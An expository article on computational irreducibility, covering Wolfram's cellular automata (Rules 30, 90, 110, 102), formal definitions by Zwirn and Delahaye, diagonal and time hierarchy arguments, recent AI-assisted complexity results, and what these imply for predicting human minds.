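# Computational irreducibility and whether minds can be predicted without simulating them

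## What computational irreducibility says

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with substantially less computation than the process itself performs. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea in the mid-1980s after experimenting with very simple computer programs. He later proposed that it applies to many natural systems, probably including human thought. If he is right about thought, then in general we can learn what a mind will do only by simulating it step by step or by waiting to see what it does.

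Much of classical physics, by contrast, can be predicted without following every step. If a pendulum of length L is released at a small angle θ₀, its angle after t seconds, ignoring friction, is θ₀ cos(t√(g/L)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Finding the angle after an hour means setting t to 3,600, which takes about as much work as finding it after one second, even though a metre-long pendulum swings roughly 1,800 times in that hour. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram (2002) makes the same point with a planet circling a star, and argues that almost all the great successes of theoretical science are shortcuts of this kind.

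Wolfram found no formula for skipping ahead in a program called Rule 30. To get its thousandth row, he had to compute the 999 rows before it.

### Rule 30 and its relatives

Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, which is a row or grid of cells that all update together by one fixed local rule. In the simplest family the cells stand in a single row, each cell is white (0) or black (1), and the new colour of a cell depends only on its own colour and those of its two immediate neighbours. Three cells can show eight patterns. A rule has to assign a new colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them by listing the patterns from 111 down to 000, writing the new colour under each, and reading the eight new colours as a binary number. The number 30 is 00011110 in binary, which gives this table:

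| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Start with one black cell and white cells everywhere else. The black cell and its two neighbours have the surroundings 001, 010 and 100, and the table turns each of them black, so row 1 is 111. In row 1 the surroundings, from left to right, are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100. The table gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 for row 2. Two more rounds produce the following:

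```
row 0          1
row 1        1 1 1
row 2      1 1 0 0 1
row 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
row 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The pattern widens by two cells a row, so computing the first n rows takes n² + 2n cell updates, or about a million for a thousand rows. Some regularity persists along the left edge, but the centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, looks like coin tosses. Wolfram has since offered prizes for proofs about that column.

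Rule 90 is just as short but behaves quite differently. A cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. From a single black cell, this rule draws triangles nested inside triangles, the same pattern as the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle. This gives a shortcut, because the cell x places from the centre in row t is black exactly when t + x is even and the binomial coefficient "t choose (t + x)/2" is odd. The coefficient is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of (t + x)/2 lines up with a 1 in the binary form of t. One million has 20 binary digits, so 20 comparisons replace computing a million rows. Wolfram gives the same number for repetitive and nested automata in general, and treats savings this large as the mark of a reducible system.

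Wolfram sorted the 256 rules into four classes, mostly by how their patterns look when grown from a random starting row. Class 1 rules quickly reach a uniform colour. Class 2 rules settle into stable or repeating stripes. Class 3 rules, such as Rule 30, stay disordered. Class 4 rules, such as Rule 110, the best known, produce small structures that travel and collide against a regular background. (A recent review, *Emergence* (2025), labels the third class "fractal", which describes the pattern Rule 90 produces from a single cell better than the one it produces from a random row.) A rule can look disordered and still have a shortcut. Rule 90 looks as disordered as Rule 30 when started from a random row, but its shortcut still works, because each cell in row t depends in a known way on a known set of cells in the starting row.

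### Turing machines and the cost of a computation

Asking whether a shortcut exists requires a standard for what computers can do and how fast. The usual standard is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a head that moves along a tape of symbols. At each step the machine reads one symbol, writes a symbol, moves the head one place left or right and changes its internal state, according to a finite table of rules. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) explain in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that the Church–Turing thesis holds that such a machine can compute whatever any other reasonable kind of computer can.

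Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can take a description of any other Turing machine, along with that machine's input, and produce the same output. An ordinary laptop is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory. Some cellular automata are universal too, with the starting row as the program, and Rule 110 is a proven example.

Computer scientists measure speed by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. A method takes O(n²) steps if, for all large n, the number of steps stays below some fixed multiple of n². Zwirn and Delahaye use the example of checking whether a string of l letters is a palindrome. A Turing machine with one tape needs O(l²) steps and a machine with two tapes needs only O(l), so doubling the length of the string quadruples the work with one tape but only doubles it with two. Adding more tapes never helps by more than this,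 because a one-tape machine can match any machine with several tapes in roughly the square of the number of steps.

The notation ignores constant factors, and the idea of a shortcut mostly does too. A faster computer runs a program sooner but doesn't make the program simpler. One can also rewrite a rule to carry out several steps at once, but Wolfram argues that the new rule is more complicated, so it may not really reduce the computation. He grants that one can always build some formula for the outcome of a process, but he requires that a shortcut also be easy to evaluate. For example, Karl Sundman found an infinite series in 1912 that gives the motion of three bodies under gravity, but it converges too slowly to be of practical help, according to Wolfram Science, the book's website.

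Writing the step number t in binary takes only about log₂ t digits. For Rule 90, the work needed to predict step t grows with the number of digits. For an irreducible process, as Wolfram notes, it grows at least as fast as t itself, which is exponential in the number of digits.

### The argument of 1985

Wolfram's *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) gives a general reason to expect that there is no shortcut for predicting many physical systems.

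1. Physical processes are computations. A physical system turns an initial state into a later one by following a law, as a computer turns input into output by following a program. Computers, for their part, are physical systems.
2. A shortcut requires a computer more powerful than the system. Whoever predicts the outcome without tracing each step must use more sophisticated computations than the system can itself perform.
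3. No physical computer is more powerful than a universal one.
4. Some physical systems can act as universal computers. No predictor is more powerful than these systems, so no general shortcut exists for them, and one can find their behaviour only by simulating or observing it.

In the 2002 book, Wolfram supports the last step with a more direct argument. Suppose a predictor could outrun a universal system from every starting state. Given the right starting state, a universal system can emulate any machine, including the predictor. The predictor would then have to outrun itself, which is impossible.

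This is a good argument against very large savings, but it doesn't fully support its conclusion. A universal system usually runs slower than the predictor it emulates, so the contradiction arises only if the predictor saves more time than the emulation adds. The argument also concerns a single method that works from every starting state, so particular cases can still be easy to predict. For example, an entirely white row under Rule 110 stays white forever. Finally, the third step is an assumption about physics. Wolfram wrote that one "expects" it to hold, provided that a finite region contains a finite amount of information and that information travels at a finite rate.

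The thesis of Wolfram's paper was that irreducible problems are common, but he didn't prove it. His examples of physical universal computers were electric circuits, gases of hard spheres among obstacles, and networks of chemical reactions. He conceded that these constructions were "arcane" and that irreducible problems would be rare if they occurred only in such systems. He also expected irreducibility in systems that are not universal, including most class 3 automata, but the argument from universality doesn't apply to them.

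### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram needed a stronger claim to extend irreducibility from a few contrived systems to most of nature. That claim, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is the centre of *A New Kind of Science*. It holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are "computations of equivalent sophistication". According to the Principle, there is essentially one highest level of computational ability, and nearly all of these processes reach it.

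The claim goes beyond universality by covering ordinary systems as well as specially built ones, and ordinary starting states as well as elaborate ones. If a rule is universal, some starting state makes it perform a sophisticated computation, but that state may be very elaborate. Wolfram asserts that a plain starting state, such as one black cell, will almost always lead to a sophisticated computation too, so long as the resulting behaviour doesn't look simple.

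A predictor has to reach the result before the system it predicts does. If Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence is true, scientists' mathematics and reasoning are only as sophisticated as a turbulent fluid, not far more so, as scientists have tended to assume. Wolfram therefore concludes that repetitive and nested behaviour is always reducible and that practically all other behaviour is irreducible.

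The Principle is a conjecture. Wolfram introduces it in the book as "a bold hypothesis", and in *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View* (2017) he says it might not be true, since Rule 30 might perform a fundamentally simpler computation than a hurricane or a brain. It is also hard to test. Wolfram admits that the most general statement can seem vague, and he expects that any version open to ordinary mathematical proof will be "largely irrelevant" to the true Principle. If a critic disproved a precise version, a defender could always reply that it was the wrong one. The words "obviously simple" cause a similar difficulty, because Rule 90 started from a random row doesn't look simple but still has a shortcut. The word "almost" allows for such cases, but then nobody can infer that a system, such as a brain, is irreducible from how it looks.

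Wolfram also cites the history of exact solutions in physics. Physicists found them for two orbiting bodies (1687), the hydrogen atom (1927) and the two-dimensional Ising model of magnetism (1944). Despite much effort, they had found none for the helium atom or the three-dimensional Ising model when the book appeared. Wolfram notes that people at first expected many of the solved cases to have broad significance in their fields, but few did. He takes this as further evidence that reducibility is usually narrow in scope. The evidence is weak, since a formula that nobody has found may still exist. Even without an exact formula, physicists have calculated the energy levels of helium very precisely by approximation.

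### Chaos, randomness, undecidability and plain expense

Writers often treat irreducibility as another name for one of these, and it is none of them.

Chaos limits prediction when information is incomplete. Small errors in the measured starting state grow until the forecast is worthless, however much computing power the forecaster has. Irreducibility concerns the work of predicting, which Wolfram stresses remains even for someone who has all the information. The map x → 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1, is chaotic. According to MathWorld's *Logistic Map*, John von Neumann suggested it in the late 1940s as a random number generator. Yet it has a complete formula, which appears in Wolfram Science's *Reduced formulas in continuous systems* and gives the value after t steps as sin²(2ᵗ arcsin √x₀). If x is written as sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so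 each step doubles θ. The doubling also explains the chaos, because 30 doublings multiply an error in θ by about a billion. Rule 30, by contrast, starts from a single black cell, which one can know perfectly, but the work of computing the rows remains.

In the strict mathematical sense, a string of digits is random if no program much shorter than the string can print it. Most strings are random in this sense. By Zwirn and Delahaye's count, fewer than one in a thousand can be printed by a program more than 10 binary digits shorter than the string. The centre column of Rule 30 looks random but is not random in this sense, because a program of a few lines can print as much of it as anyone wants, though it may take a long time. A random string has no short program, but a computer can print it quickly from a program that contains the whole string.

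A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. The classic example is whether a given Turing machine will ever stop. For cellular automata, Wolfram asks whether a pattern will die out, start to repeat or grow forever. In one of his examples, 36 steps are enough to find out, but if a pattern keeps changing, an observer may never be able to stop and be sure. Questions about physical systems can also be undecidable. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) showed that a single particle in a suitable three-dimensional force field can simulate a Turing machine. Almost every question about the particle's long-term motion is then undecidable, even for someone who knows exactly how it started.

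These questions are about endless time, whereas a question about a definite time can always be answered eventually by simulation. For example, computing the centre cell of Rule 30 in row one million takes at most about a trillion cell updates. Human lives are finite, so irreducibility bears on the prediction of people much more directly than undecidability does.

Of the four, needing a lot of computation is perhaps the easiest to mistake for irreducibility. Wolfram's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (January 2026) examines all 4,096 Turing machines with two internal states and two symbols. Machine 378 can take 2ⁿ⁺² − 3 steps on a number of n binary digits, or more than four million steps for 20 digits. It works like a binary counter, and when it stops, the tape holds the number it started with. Another machine in the same set gets that result in one step. A long computation may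 just be inefficient, so calling it irreducible requires knowing something about every other method of reaching the same answer. Similarly, simulating a human brain takes a lot of computation because it has around 100 billion neurons, but a method that needs less might give the same predictions.

### What it would mean to predict a mind

Wolfram's claim about minds is an application of the Principle, and he offers it as a suspicion. He writes in the 2002 book that the steps in a train of thought probably follow definite rules, and that the resulting computation is often sophisticated enough to be irreducible. He attributes the apparent freedom of the will to this irreducibility. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025), he writes that most neural activity is "mired in computational irreducibility", but that conscious thought is a thin thread of concepts the brain extracts from it. In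 his account, brains cope with an irreducible world by exploiting "pockets of computational reducibility", regular features that let them jump ahead without simulating every detail. If thoughts have regularities of this kind, an outside observer might exploit them too. So even on Wolfram's account, how predictable a mind is depends heavily on what one wants to predict and when.

Computational irreducibility applies most directly to exact prediction of a mind, which means getting every word or every firing of a neuron right from a full description of the brain and of everything that reaches its senses. If a mind is irreducible, exact prediction is still possible in principle, but only by a simulation that does about as much computation as the mind does.

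A forecaster may not need to predict everything a mind does, only the likely choice between two options or the average behaviour of a thousand people. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to find the right variables. Its example is the air in a room, whose molecules move chaotically even though its pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple gas law pV = nRT. The example is sound, but the conclusion is too strong, because the gas law can't be used to predict where one molecule will be in a minute. Only evidence about minds can settle whether they have anything like a pressure or a temperature.

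Irreducibility concerns how much computation a prediction requires, but predicting a mind before it acts also depends on how fast that computation runs. According to Wolfram Science's *History of computational irreducibility*, people in the 1950s and 1960s often discussed whether computer calculations could run faster than the actual weather. A simulation that skips nothing can still finish early if the hardware is fast enough. Neurons take a few milliseconds to respond and electronic switches take far less than a millionth of a second, but a computer would have to keep up with billions of neurons working at once. An irreducible mind might therefore be predictable in time, given a fast enough machine and a complete enough description to start from. Even if a mind's computation could be shortened, the prediction might come too late if collecting the data took longer than the person took to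 decide.

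## What mathematics has proved about systems with no shortcut

Proving that a system has no shortcut requires a definition of a shortcut. Wolfram (2002) wrote that predicting an irreducible system takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". In *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), the philosopher of science Tabatabaei Ghomi calls this statement "utterly ambiguous" and uses a colony of bacteria to explore what it could mean.

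A colony starts with one bacterium, every bacterium splits in two once per generation, and none die. One program finds the size of the colony after n generations by going through each generation and adding one for every bacterium present. It performs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 additions, so it takes O(2ⁿ) steps. A second program doubles the total once per generation, which takes O(n) steps. A third calculates 2ⁿ by repeated squaring, which takes only O(log n) multiplications. For 20 generations, the first program needs 1,048,575 additions, the second needs 20 doublings, and the third needs five multiplications (2², 2⁴, 2⁵, 2¹⁰ and 2²⁰).

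Which programs are shortcuts depends on what counts as a step in the colony's growth. If each cell division is a step, the adding program takes as many steps as the colony, and doubling is an enormous shortcut. If each generation is a step, the doubling program takes as many steps as the colony, and only the formula is a shortcut.

Tabatabaei Ghomi reads the mathematician Rudy Rucker as equating irreducibility with the lack of a closed formula. But a shortcut doesn't have to use a formula. The doubling program uses none, and it is 50,000 times quicker than the adding program at 20 generations. Zwirn (2023) also points out in *Explaining Emergence* that the word "formula" is vague until someone lists the operations a formula may contain.

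### A definition based on the route

Zwirn and Delahaye proposed a definition of computational irreducibility that covers the route a computation takes as well as its speed. Zwirn revised it in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013). The definition applies to any function f that turns one whole number into another. For a cellular automaton, f(n) can be row n read as a binary number.

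1. An *enumerating machine* for f is a Turing machine that, given n, writes f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n), in that order, on its output tape. This is step-by-step simulation.
2. An *approximation* of an enumerating machine writes a series of other results, r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. A fixed second machine must be able to turn each rᵢ into f(i) in at most about T(i)/i steps, where T(i) is the time that the fastest machine of any kind takes to compute f(i).
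3. The function is *irreducible* if every Turing machine that computes it, fast or slow, does so for infinitely many n by running an approximation and then converting the last result into f(n). It is *strongly irreducible* if every machine has to do this for every n.

Without the allowance for approximations, a machine could too easily get around the definition. It could compute Rule 30 with black and white exchanged and reverse the colours only at the end. It would never write down an earlier row of Rule 30, but it wouldn't be taking a shortcut. The limit T(i)/i is the average time per step, so a conversion may take about as long as one more step of the process. The original version of the definition set a lower limit, which left too little time even to write out a row of Rule 30.

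The phrase "infinitely many n" allows for functions that are easy to compute for some n. For example, if f is strongly irreducible, we can define a new function that takes the values of f at odd numbers and equals 1 at every even number. Its values at even numbers are trivial, but the rest are as hard to compute as before.

Zwirn proves that no machine can compute a strongly irreducible function faster than the best enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. By definition, any machine that computes f(n) passes through r₁ to rₙ. A modified version stops at each of these n points, converts rᵢ into f(i), writes that down and carries on. The conversions add about n × T(n)/n = T(n) steps in all, which at most multiplies the running time by a constant. The modified version is an enumerating machine, so it can't be faster than the best one, and the original can't be faster by more than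 a constant factor.

The converse fails because a process might have no shortcut, with every way of computing its result taking just as long, and yet some of those ways might have nothing in common with the process's own steps. Zwirn's definition excludes such a process. The definition also relies on a convention that machines write their intermediate results on the output tape. Without it, a machine could follow every step on its other tapes and appear to have skipped them.

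Zwirn and Delahaye first tried simpler tests for irreducibility. One was the length of the shortest program that prints row n. An automaton that adds a black cell at each end of a black block can pass this test, even though its rows are easy to predict. Another was the time the shortest program takes to print the row, which the physicist Charles Bennett calls logical depth. This test fails for functions whose only values are 0 and 1, because a trivial program can print either digit immediately, however hard it was to find out which one is correct. Zwirn and Delahaye concluded that irreducibility is a property of the whole sequence of states, not of any one state.

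### The search for an example

Neither paper proves that any function meets the definition. Zwirn called this an open problem in 2013, and in 2023 he still listed Rule 110 as a case to be proved.

Zwirn and Delahaye's original candidates included 2ⁿ written in base 10, the factorial n! and the nth prime number, but all three have shortcuts. Listing all the powers of 2 up to 2ⁿ takes at least about n² steps, because the numbers grow longer and a machine has to write each one. Repeated squaring with fast multiplication reaches 2ⁿ in little more than n steps. Multiplying the factors in balanced groups gives a similar shortcut for n!. In 1985, Jeffrey Lagarias, Victor Miller and Andrew Odlyzko published a method that counts the primes below a limit without finding each one, in a time that grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the limit. Narrowing down the limit then gives the nth prime without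 listing the others. Zwirn acknowledged in a 2013 paper that a machine can compute powers and factorials without going through all the earlier values.

That paper proposes new candidates. One is a function f(n), which counts how many of the first n strings in a numbered list of all strings of 0s and 1s pass a chosen test. Zwirn writes that in general there seems to be no way to find f(n) except to test each of those strings. The 1985 method does give a shortcut when the test is whether a string is a prime number in binary. In 2023 Zwirn added Langton's ant, a marker that moves over a grid, turning right on black squares and left on white ones and changing the colour of each square it leaves. On a white grid it moves irregularly for about 10,000 steps and then builds a straight road in a pattern that repeats every 104 steps. From then on, anyone can calculate where it will be, so the ant can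 be irreducible only for other starting patterns.

These failures show how hard such a proof is, since it has to cover every possible program, including those that use mathematics nobody has thought of. Some problems don't even have a fastest program to compare with. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for certain artificial problems, any program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. Zwirn excludes such problems.

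### A program that defies its predictor

A weaker statement, that no single predictor can be substantially faster than every process it predicts, has a short proof. Suppose a program P takes the text of any program that outputs yes or no, along with that program's input, and predicts the output. For a chosen time limit of t steps, we can write a program D that does the following.

1. It receives the text of some program.
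2. It runs P to predict what that program outputs when given its own text as input. It stops P after t steps if P has not finished.
3. If P predicted yes, D outputs no. In all other cases, D outputs yes.

When D is given its own text, P has to predict D. If P finishes within t steps, D outputs the opposite of P's prediction, so the prediction is wrong. A predictor that is never wrong must therefore take more than t steps here. D takes only t steps, plus a few to copy the text, count steps and reverse the answer, so P can't finish appreciably before D does.

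The time limit is needed to ensure that D always stops. Without it, if P worked by simulating D, then D would run P, P would simulate D running P, and neither would ever finish.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after a proof by Georg Cantor about lists of infinite sequences. Alan Turing used one in 1936 to show that no program can always determine whether another program will stop. The physicist Seth Lloyd has applied the idea to people who try to predict their own decisions.

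The argument shows only that P fails to predict D. Another predictor might do very well. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns overcame this weakness in 1965 with the time hierarchy theorem, which gives problems that no fast program solves. Their proof replaces P with whichever program is supplied as input. Let E be a program that takes a program's text, of length n, runs that program on its own text for up to T(n) steps, and outputs the opposite of the result. Suppose some program Q solved the same problem as E within T(n) steps. Given its own text, Q would have to output the opposite of what it outputs, which is impossible.

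E takes longer than T(n) steps because it has to interpret whatever program it receives. The theorem therefore leaves a gap between sufficient and insufficient time, which is slightly more than a factor of log n in the form quoted by Zwirn and Delahaye. For example, some problems can be solved in O(n² log² n) steps but not in O(n²). The same holds for n³, n⁴ and any other limit that a machine can count out as it runs.

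The theorem requires no unproved assumptions, and it improves on Wolfram's 1985 argument, which did not quantify how much emulation slows a universal computer. A good universal Turing machine with several tapes is slower than the machine it emulates by only a logarithmic factor. Zwirn and Delahaye deduce that nobody can speed up such a universal machine by more than a factor of about log² n. Any larger saving would carry over to every machine it emulates, including those that solve the hard problems of the time hierarchy theorem.

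### Constant factors

All these results ignore constant factors, and the linear speed-up theorem shows why they have to. If a Turing machine takes f(n) steps, then for any positive ε, however small, another machine does the same job in εf(n) + n steps. The new machine bundles many tape cells into a single symbol from a larger alphabet, so each of its steps replaces many of the original's, but it needs a much longer table of rules.

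The same trick works for cellular automata. In Rule 30, for example, a cell's colour ten rows ahead depends on 21 cells in the current row. A table of all 2²¹ (about two million) possible patterns of those cells gives the colour in every case, so one lookup per cell replaces ten updates. Speeding up Rule 30 by a constant factor therefore would not show that it is reducible.

This doesn't contradict the diagonal argument. Each faster machine is made to measure for one program, whereas P had to predict all of them.

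A constant-factor speedup may still be enough for a forecaster, however. A method that halves the work of an overnight calculation can deliver the result before midnight. Tabatabaei Ghomi makes a related point with a deliberately wasteful version of the doubling program for bacteria. It still takes O(n) steps, but the ordinary doubling program always finishes first and so can predict its result. Until n = 10, even the O(2ⁿ) adding program is faster than the wasteful one. A process that is irreducible in Zwirn's sense may therefore still be predictable ahead of time, though the forecaster can be faster only by a constant factor.

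### How Rule 110 computes

The hard problems constructed to prove the time hierarchy theorem are artificial. Rule 110 is a much more natural system, and the proofs about it are of a different kind. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram in the 1990s, proved that Rule 110 is a universal computer and published the proof in 2004.

Cook didn't build a Turing machine directly out of cells. He used an intermediate system called a cyclic tag system, which has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of shorter strings. At each step, the system removes the first symbol of the string. If that symbol was 1, it adds the current entry on the list to the end of the string. If it was 0, it adds nothing. Either way it moves on to the next entry, returning to the top after the last. With the list "11, 10" and the starting string 1, the first five steps give:

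```
1 → 11 → 110 → 1011 → 01110 → 1110
```

Cyclic tag systems are simple, but they can emulate any Turing machine. Cook proved this by showing that they can emulate an older type of tag system, which John Cocke and Marvin Minsky had proved universal in the 1960s.

The remaining step was to make Rule 110 behave like a cyclic tag system. The rule has a regular background, a pattern 14 cells wide that repeats every seven rows. Small structures called gliders stand still or move across this background at fixed speeds. Stationary gliders in the middle of Cook's starting row represent the string. An endless stream of gliders arrives from the right, carrying the entries on the list over and over. When an entry meets a 1, the collision removes the 1 and lets the entry through to the far end of the string, where a second stream of gliders, from the left, turns it into new stationary symbols. When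 an entry meets a 0, both disappear. Much of the proof consists of finding spacings at which every collision has the right result.

Cook's theorem relies on an elaborate starting row, with repeating patterns that extend endlessly in both directions, so it doesn't apply to Rule 110 started from a single black cell.

A system that can simulate a universal system is itself universal. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) assigned Rules 36, 37 and 5 to successive cells in a repeating order. Each of these rules alone produces only frozen or oscillating patterns. In the mixture, a block of three cells can represent one cell of Rule 110, and three steps reproduce one step of Rule 110 exactly. The mixture can therefore run any computation that Rule 110 can, using three times as many cells and steps. This shows that rules that are trivial to predict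 individually can combine into a system whose long-term behavior no general method can predict.

### How hard Rule 110 is to predict

Universality alone puts no useful limit on shortcuts, because an emulation can be extremely slow. In Cook's construction, the number of steps Rule 110 needed could grow exponentially with the number of steps the Turing machine took. A fast way to predict Rule 110 might therefore not have helped predict Turing machines.

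Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed this obstacle in 2006. They started from Turing machines with a circular tape and a head that moves only clockwise. These machines suit a cyclic tag system because it also works through its string in one direction. With this change, Rule 110 emulates T steps of a Turing machine in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of T.

Together with the time hierarchy theorem, this rules out a shortcut for Rule 110 that works from every starting row and is nearly as fast as Rule 90's. The time Rule 90's shortcut takes grows with the number of digits in t, the row number. Suppose Rule 110 had a shortcut whose time grew only as a power of the number of digits in t and of the length of the starting pattern. One could then predict a Turing machine a million steps ahead in little more time than it takes to predict it a thousand steps ahead. Problems that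 provably take exponential time could be solved quickly, which contradicts the theorem.

Smaller shortcuts may still exist. Simulating t rows of Rule 110 takes about t² cell updates when the starting pattern is short. If Rule 110 takes about Tᵏ steps to emulate T steps of a Turing machine, the argument excludes only predictors that need far fewer than t^(1/k) steps. The theorem doesn't rule out predictors between these two figures.

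Neary and Woods also proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, a result that concerns parallel computing. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the problem is to find the colour of a given cell after t steps, with t counted as part of the size. Simulation solves it in polynomial time, so it belongs to P. It is P-complete because one can translate every other problem in P into this one.

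Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, explain why this suggests that parallel computing won't help much. The standard P-complete problem is to find the output of a network of logic gates. Each gate is easy to evaluate once its inputs are known, but there is no obvious way to skip ahead. Liu and colleagues call a problem "inherently serial" if no family of circuits can solve it with a number of gates polynomial in the input size n and a number of layers that grows only as a power of log n. If such circuits could solve any one P-complete problem, they could solve every problem in P.

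That would be surprising, but Liu and colleagues treat its impossibility as a "widely held belief", not a theorem. So the claim that Rule 110 is inherently serial depends on an unproven assumption, unlike the limit that follows from the time hierarchy theorem.

Even if the belief is true, Liu and colleagues conclude more than it supports. They write that finding a cell in row N of Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence. P-completeness would rule out a parallel method that needs about log N rounds, but one that needs √N rounds could still exist, and it would reach row one million in a thousand rounds instead of a million. They do add that a parallel method may solve most of the cases that occur in practice, or solve a hard problem approximately.

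Tabatabaei Ghomi discusses another reading of irreducibility, on which a process is irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. This reading also assumes that P and NP are different. Lance Fortnow's post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, includes P versus NP in a list of questions AI had not solved.

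### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, one of the assumptions complexity theorists relied on most heavily turned out to be false. It concerned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each naming three variables and requiring at least one of them to have the value stated for it, true or false. The question is whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ choices. Cleverer methods than trying every choice had reduced the 2 to about 1.3, but the time they took still grew exponentially.

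In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that for some fixed c greater than zero, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers then used it to derive lower limits on the number of steps needed for many other problems, such as finding large groups of mutually connected points in a network.

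Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. Here 2^o(n) means that the exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n. The method also counts the solutions, which is harder. One of Anthropic's Claude models found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input, and the proof is in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. OpenAI independently reached a similar result and announced it first. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the exponent in OpenAI's method grows as n log log n/√(log n), and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

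The refutation doesn't affect the diagonal argument or the time hierarchy theorem, which never depended on the hypothesis. It also doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because the new methods still take longer than any polynomial when n is large. The assumption behind P-completeness is unaffected too, since it concerns problems already solvable in polynomial time. The new methods don't provide a shortcut for Rule 30 either, because they speed up a search among many possibilities, and Rule 30 has only one path to follow.

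OpenAI's method has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method just tries every possibility unless a puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Fortnow expects that no version of the method will ever beat the programs engineers already use for such puzzles.

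The episode is still a reason for caution about the evidence behind claims of irreducibility. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from about two years earlier on why people believed various problems to be hard. One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find a fast method, which the draft describes as "not mathematical evidence". A better reason, in the case of P and NP, was that a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for everything in NP. Neary and Woods's work gives the case for Rule 110 some support of this second kind, while the case for Rule 30 rests only on failed attempts to find a shortcut.

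There are proofs that certain natural problems have no faster method, and AI has begun to produce them. In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. A month later it proved that no method built from arithmetic operations can do better. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) records that its author had never considered the possibility of such a proof. There could be a similar surprise for Rule 30, either a shortcut or a proof that none exists.

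### From theorems to a particular brain

Even if someone proved the strongest result one could hope for, that some class of brain-like systems is both universal and irreducible, we could infer little from the proof about whether a forecaster can predict a particular person.

Most of these theorems concern the worst case. No single method can decide every case of the halting problem, but Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that several methods might each handle a broad range of cases correctly. A universal computer also runs programs that are easy to predict, such as a laptop's clock. Even if we knew that a brain could in principle carry out any computation, we would not know from that which computations it carries out when a person chooses lunch. The hard cases in the diagonal proofs are programs written to contradict a predictor. People are seldom in that position because they rarely know what has been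 predicted about them.

The theorems also describe how the required computation grows as n increases without limit. But an 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, and the brain is limited in size too. A bound that holds only for very large n might never apply within a lifetime, just as the new methods for 3-SAT never help with any formula that a computer could store.

Theorems about computing time can't rule out a fast program for a single finite result because, as Zwirn and Delahaye observe, the fastest program for any fixed result simply prints it. Some program would immediately print whatever a person will say tomorrow, but the difficulty is knowing today which program that is. To apply the theorems, one would have to replace the person with an endless family of ever larger brains or ever longer lives. A worst-case theorem about that family would guarantee only that some of its members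 were hard to predict.

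## Computer experiments that look for shortcuts in simple programs

To prove that a program has no shortcut, researchers would have to rule out every other program. A single example is enough to prove that a shortcut exists, so they have run many simple programs and searched for faster ways to get exactly the same results. The search succeeds completely for a cellular automaton called Rule 102.

Under Rule 102, a cell turns black if exactly one of two cells is black: the cell itself or its right-hand neighbour. With white as 0 and black as 1, the new colour is the exclusive-or of the two old ones. This operation, written ⊕, gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match. If a(t, i) is the colour of cell i in row t, the rule is

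a(t + 1, i) = a(t, i) ⊕ a(t, i + 1).

Applying the rule twice gives

a(t + 2, i) = a(t, i) ⊕ a(t, i + 1) ⊕ a(t, i + 1) ⊕ a(t, i + 2) = a(t, i) ⊕ a(t, i + 2).

The middle cell appears twice and cancels, because any colour combined with itself gives 0. Two steps therefore work just like one step, except that the second cell is two places away. Two of these double steps make a jump of four rows by the same cancellation, two of those make a jump of eight, and so on. In general,

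a(2ⁿ, i) = a(0, i) ⊕ a(0, i + 2ⁿ).

Comparing two cells of the starting row gives the value of a cell in row 1,024 in a single operation. Direct simulation has to compute that cell, two cells in the row above, three in the row above that, and so on up to 1,024 cells in row 1, for a total of 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 cell updates.

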